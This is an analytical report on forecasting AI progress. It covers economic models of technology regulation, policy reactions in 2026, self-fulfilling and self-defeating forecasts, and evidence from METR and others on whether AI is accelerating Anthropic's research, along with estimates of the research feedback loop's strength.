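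This result depends on a planner who reacts immediately and optimally, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides (2025) list as a condition for preferring faster AI. Another condition is that the danger comes mainly from having a technology, or at least does not rise much faster than the pace of development. If running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster development may raise total risk. In their newest version (December 2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, so growth could still be too fast.

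The planner also has no rivals. In an online discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, may develop dangerous technology because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the safety response, and that people may underestimate the risk if the values of a powerful AI become fixed before anyone recognises it.

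For forecasting AI, the model's most important omission is a way for the planner to delay the technology, which grows on a fixed schedule. The planner can react by changing how much it spends on making AI safer to use.

### Learning about harm before adopting AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a government that doesn't yet know whether a new technology is dangerous. Each industry can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, it does more damage the more powerful it is, and some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back.

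In their example, society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one lowers the odds that it will ever come by about 5 percent. The estimated chance drops to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The government lets the least dangerous industries switch first, and the others follow as it becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

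The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce it in every industry. If it improves by 3.8 percent, the plan takes almost 60 years. Solving the equations shows that the first industry adopts it after about 18 years in the first case and 9 years in the second. The faster-improving technology is first adopted sooner because its benefits grow quickly. It takes longer to reach the most dangerous industries because its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come.

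This caution depends on large damages, as the summary of the published version (2024) states. It also depends on how society learns about the danger. In the model, society learns simply as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if regulators learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better, since they learn little by waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator either approves an AI system at once or orders a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

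Acemoglu and Lensman list other simplifications, including a society that is risk-neutral and has no way to prevent misuse while still using the technology. Their model also requires the new technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which society discounts the future (4 percent a year in the example), so it can't represent explosive growth. The technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the model omits the investment loop, through which slower adoption would slow AI development.

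### Reactions in 2026

Voters and governments reacted to AI in 2026, some against it and some in its favour. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing a count by CNBC, reports that on November 3 US voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. The measures restrict construction, but they have not measurably slowed AI. Companies train today's models in data centres that already exist, and a developer who cancels a project in one town may build in another. A count of cancelled projects therefore overstates the computing capacity lost. If the opposition spreads, its main effect will come years later, on where companies can build and how much building costs them.

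In September, companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps don't cap computing or research, and their deadlines have not yet passed, so they can hardly have changed the pace of AI progress. They could still help governments respond sooner if auditors notice an acceleration that governments would otherwise miss.

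The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In early December, the Commission was reportedly still preparing its first formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. These powers may already make companies more careful, but nobody has shown that they have slowed development.

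Public spending has the opposite effect. The EU plans to build seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). That is around 5 percent of what the five largest US companies are expected to spend in 2026 alone, and the centres will add computing only once they are built.

Some people in the industry want a slowdown too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an August proposal from the AI Futures Project for pacing US development.

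The reactions so far are evidence that a forecast should allow for policy, but they are almost no help in choosing the numbers for a reaction rule. METR's measured doubling time shortened during 2026, which rules out a large slowdown in capability up to November, but it can't show whether progress would have been slightly faster without the new rules.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments and investors react to forecasts as well as to AI itself. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning leads to a successful pause in AI development. It is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely, as when a prediction of very capable AI persuades investors to pay for the computing power used to build it.

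Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that a trusted public forecast changes the economy, and that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that it does not have to. Let F be the published forecast and R(F) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

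F = R(F)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. If F and R(F) both lie between 0 and 1, and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one fixed point must exist. On a square chart with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

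Suppose, for example, that AI has an 80 percent chance of automating AI research by 2028 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing one alarms governments, and every 10 points in the forecast lower the chance by 6 points:

R(F) = 0.8 − 0.6F

If the forecaster publishes the original 80 percent, the chance falls to 32 percent. If the forecaster then publishes 32 percent, governments relax and the chance rises to 61 percent. A forecast of 50 percent is correct, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecaster could also reach 50 percent by continuing to revise, since the next values are 44, 54 and 48 percent, and later ones settle at 50. If every 10 points in the forecast lowered the chance by more than 10 points, each revision would overshoot the correct forecast by more than the last.

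*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a company that retrains a model on new data may be using data that the model's earlier predictions changed. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own predictions produce. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model when people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

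A stable forecast is not necessarily a good one. Suppose investors will fund a large expansion of computing only if the published chance of automation is at least 50 percent, and the true chance is 80 percent with the expansion and 20 percent without it. Forecasts of 20 and 80 percent would each be correct if published, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose one over the other, even though they lead to very different futures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two routes to accuracy, learning about the world as it is and steering the world to fit the predictions.

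When a government reacts at a threshold, there can be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose it restricts AI once the published chance of an event reaches 50 percent, and the restrictions lower the true chance from 80 percent to 20. Any forecast below 50 percent is then too low, because the true chance stays at 80 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, because the true chance falls to 20. The 1954 result doesn't apply because the true chance jumps at the threshold. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a related problem in a model of a whole market economy, where a correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on very narrow data.

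Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In the example, they could publish 49 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half. The average forecast and the average chance of automation would then both be 50 percent. But each forecast would be wrong by about 30 points, and Perdomo shows that forecasts that are right on average in this way can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also learns from many repeated forecasts, whereas the first automation of AI research by AI is a one-time event.

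Forecasters also need to know how much people will believe them. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the correct forecast depends on how much people believe it. If governments in the first example only half trust the forecaster and so react half as strongly, R(F) becomes 0.8 − 0.3F and the correct forecast rises from 50 to 62 percent. Nobody has measured how strongly governments or investors react to AI forecasts, so forecasters can't yet do this calculation for AI.

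### Whether to model policy

This lack of data is the best argument against reaction rules. Researchers have measured AI capability for years, but a modeller who writes that governments will act 18 months after some threshold is guessing the threshold, the delay and the effect. A detailed rule could make a forecast look more reliable than it is. Past behaviour would also be a poor guide, because governments have never faced AI of this kind and the Lucas critique applies to their behaviour too.

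Conditional forecasts are also more useful to a government deciding what to do. It needs to know what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't, as health officials did during the Ebola epidemic. An unconditional forecast can mislead the government. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a dangerous outcome because the government will probably intervene, the government may take the 30 percent as a reason not to intervene.

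But many readers don't set policy. A pension fund, a university or a small country has to plan for what other people will do, and a forecast that assumes no intervention leaves out how governments will respond. Readers who treat it as a prediction are in effect using a reaction rule in which governments never respond. That rule is also a guess, and the ballot measures and the EU's powers make it unlikely to be right.

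A forecaster can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the forecast outcome under each policy separately from the probability that the policy is adopted.

| Policy through 2028 | Chance of the policy | Chance of automated AI research by 2028 under it |
|---|---|---|
| No major change | 60% | 70% |
| Restrictions in time to matter | 25% | 20% |
| Subsidised race | 15% | 85% |

The unconditional chance is 0.60 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 85 = 60 percent. A government can ignore the policy probabilities in the middle column and compare the policies directly. A reader who disagrees about politics can change those probabilities without touching the rest. If the chance of restrictions is between 10 and 40 percent, and the chance of no major change is adjusted to compensate, the result stays between 52 and 67 percent. Even a rough guess about policy therefore gives a much narrower range than the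 20 to 85 percent spanned by the individual policies.

These responses matter more in longer-range forecasts. A forecast for 2027 can mostly leave out new legislation, because a law that takes two years will arrive too late, though an emergency order or a voluntary pause could still change the outcome. Over ten years, governments have time to react, reconsider and react again, so assuming they never will is harder to defend than using a rough rule for how they react.

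## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 mainly because of one measurement. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. METR also guessed that AI itself had caused most of the increase, though the cause is even harder to measure than the pace.

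### Why a faster trend does not reveal its cause

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and have just gained 29 in a year. At least four things could have happened:

- AI tools helped the company's researchers find improvements sooner
- the company used more computing
- a new training method gave a large gain that the company cannot repeat
- the company tuned its models to the kinds of question in the index.

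Only the first is the research loop. Several explanations fit the same data, which economists call an *identification problem*. The table shows three invented paths that all reach 29 points after a year.

| Path | Points after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 21.5 | 29 | 44 |
| A steady, faster pace | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| A pace that keeps rising | 11 | 29 | 86 |

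The paths differ at six months, but the difference is hard to detect because a company finishes only a few models a year and its scores are noisy. After two years the paths are far apart. Even then, a rising pace would not show that AI is the cause, since a company that buys computing ever faster can also produce one. Finding the cause requires information from inside the company about its computing, its staff and how they use AI.

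### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff studied whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

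The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

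According to the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old pace. The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

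METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean its real acceleration is smaller than it appears. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Most of the team estimated that the pace was about twice the old one, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a person can easily grade. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this condition and described Anthropic as developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago.

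Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it. Brinsa recounts that one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

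Outsiders can dispute the 1.9 measurement, but they cannot check the 80 percent figure and have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

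Earlier public statements were more cautious. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version of the report and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

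### A late gain from training models to reason

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts the blogger began in 2024, offers the most specific rival explanation, responding to METR's report by comparing companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced training for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up once by a similar amount, Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning later.

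This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since some of them had their gain before October 2025. Epoch AI found some support for this. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

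A gain of this kind should eventually run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update to METR's data, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable part of computing spending. Suppose a company's total training computing grows 4-fold a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1 percent to 10 percent in the first year and to 50 percent in the second. Computing for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second, but only 4-fold a year after that unless its share rises further.

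The slowdown had not begun by November. Time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year according to the post, and the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update implies the same rate. This is some evidence against an explanation based only on reasoning training, although reinforcement learning's share may still be rising.

Another possibility is a jump from one unusually good model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leading model of spring 2026, also fits the data well if the pace afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one, but that a jump alone does not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a jump with no change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Including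 those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's pace has risen, but much weaker public evidence about why. METR and nostalgebraist both think that other factors mattered in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace up since then, and the redacted evidence matters most for that question.

### How much faster do researchers work?

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI helps researchers. METR first tried the cleanest method, a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed it was speeding them up (METR, 2025).

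The trial has become hard to repeat. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those programmers probably gain the most from it, so the results now understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

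Surveys cost less but have other problems. METR (2026) ran one in the spring and noted that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It asked separately about speed and the value of the work because the two can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take makes charts ten times as fast, but nine of them may be worth little. METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, citing the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions.

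The October figures from Anthropic's staff are even rougher. Staff voted with emoji in the company's chat system, and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what it could mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and coding and other work are partial substitutes for each other, then

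gain in research output per person = 8^0.5 = 2.8

This calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps only with coding. Infobae reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. With that figure, the same formula gives 6.7, but quality is less likely to have held up when the amount of code grew so quickly.

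Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes a measure of the share of the company's research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models provide the ratings behind this estimate. Taking over tasks also increases total output less than the share may suggest. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and helped with nothing else, people would have 35 percent more time for each remaining task (1/0.74 = 1.35).

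Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

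Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be right. AI might contribute much of the progress while only offsetting the growing difficulty of research, or the situation may have changed in those six weeks. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and nobody has assessed Google DeepMind as METR assessed Anthropic.

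### Why staff gains are larger than gains in overall progress

A 12-fold gain for staff and a twofold gain in progress are easier to reconcile than they look, as Ajeya Cotra explains in a commentary on METR's assessment (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one source of effective compute. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training runs keep growing at the old rate. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

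Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments do not increase, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in algorithmic progress, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months researchers need an even larger speedup to maintain the same rate of progress. Cotra roughly estimates the required labour speedup at 10 times, which is close to what the staff reported, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

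A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate each other's work. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied this strict definition to Anthropic's earlier report of a fourfold gain and described a true fourfold gain as very unlikely.

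The calculation depends on computing for experiments staying on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. When AI makes researchers faster, they can use more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong reason to buy computing for them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

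Suppose the speed of software progress has doubled. If labour alone caused this, labour must have risen 3.5-fold. If labour and research computing rose equally, each only had to double, and the doubling of labour by itself would have raised the speed of progress by 46 percent. In that case, AI's direct help accounts for less than half of the acceleration, well below METR's 80 percent.

Tadepalli's argument is about computing for experiments, so METR's finding that computing for training did not cause the acceleration does not address it. If Anthropic bought the computing for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the increase indirectly. But this effect is partly the investment loop, which stops when a company runs short of money or chips.

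### Is the research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

An acceleration caused by AI does not have to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 to find out whether this one is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three quantities around the research loop, where a product above 1 means that progress would keep speeding up with outside inputs held fixed:

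- the returns to research, which they set at 1, so that 1 percent more research effort eventually gives 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency
- the response of capability to efficiency, set at 6.5, so that 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points
- the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research productivity.

The last of these must be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

or about 15 percent. At that value, 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raise research productivity by 1 percent, which in turn gives another 1 percent of efficiency.

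To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues use reports that AI has made engineers about four times as productive since the launch of coding agents. ECI scores rose by about 16 points over that period, so each point added

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 percent has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

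The October reports from Anthropic's staff do not clearly show such a rise. If their gain went from 4-fold in April to 12-fold in October while the company's index rose by about 15 points, each point added only about 7 percent to the gain. This is a weak test because the two figures come from separate, informal reports. Still, even a 12-fold gain can leave the loop below the threshold if capability also rises quickly.

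The fourfold gain is one of the weakest inputs because it describes how productive engineers feel, whereas the formula requires the gain in total research effort, including experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold gain for staff is only a twofold gain for research. This works out to 4 percent per ECI point and lowers the strength of the loop to 0.28.

Errors in the returns to research could move the answer the other way. The returns are proportional to the logarithm of annual efficiency growth, so replacing the older estimate of 3-fold a year with the newer 10-fold multiplies them by 2.1. If nothing else changed, each ECI point would need to raise research productivity by only 7 percent to reach the threshold, and the loop would already be above it. The real effect would probably be smaller, because faster efficiency growth would also mean that each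 efficiency gain had added fewer ECI points.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing companies spend on running AI for research, and staff counts do not separate researchers from other employees. The amount of computing used to train models since 2024 is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and types of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

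### How a loop below the threshold can double the pace

A loop with a strength of 0.56 can still speed up progress a great deal while computing and staff keep growing. Every 1 percent that these outside inputs add to effective compute leads to another 0.56 percent through AI, then 0.31 percent, then 0.18 percent and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 percent

So if the loop keeps the same strength, effective compute eventually settles into growing 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. A loop well below the threshold could therefore produce roughly the pace METR measured, which is about twice the old one. If AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace has settled, the loop's strength is 0.41. If the pace is still rising, the loop may be stronger.

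Only a halt in the growth of computing and staff would show which side of the threshold the feedback loop is on. No leading company has tried this, and while computing and staff keep growing, a year of faster progress could occur on either side of the threshold.

Tom Davidson makes the same distinction in his response to METR (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He splits the loop into three steps:

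- Better AI adds more to research labour than he had thought.
- Extra labour adds more to total research than he had thought, because progress doubled before a shortage of experiments held it back. That rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later.
- Extra research adds a little more to capability than he had thought, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came easily.

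The second point relies on labour having sped up while computing did not. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks. Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should be more impressed by the third step, since something made progress faster. He also expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never becomes self-sustaining, and he thinks society cannot handle that speed.

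### What the AI Futures Project changed

The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion. If the pace of progress has risen by 90 percent and AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues infer the same figure, and estimate that it puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.

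They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and their full model.

| Method | Does AI's help speed up progress further? | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste improves at its recent pace | No | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | No | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's self-reported productivity | No | mid-2028 |
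| Full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 times | Yes | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters. Compared with this method, further automation brings the date forward by at most five to seven months. Part of that difference arises because AI in the matching runs usually starts with better research taste. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends much more on today's measured pace than on how the feedback loop behaves from now on. The loop matters more for later milestones, such as the estimated 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

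The full model's date comes from an unusual group of simulations. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 times by November, and Lifland and colleagues kept only runs like these. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's help grows more slowly in these runs than in most that match only the November figure.

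This procedure changes the parameter values but keeps the equations. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, the equations may be wrong, and the surviving runs may match the data for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

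Their starting figure of 1.7 also combines METR's main estimate with METR's guess about the cause. The table shows AI's contribution under other combinations, with 50 percent as Tadepalli's upper limit for AI's share.

| Overall pace | If AI caused 50 percent of the rise | If AI caused 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.52 |

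According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the overall pace, AI's contribution would be within that range or just above it, so the report would hardly have been surprising.
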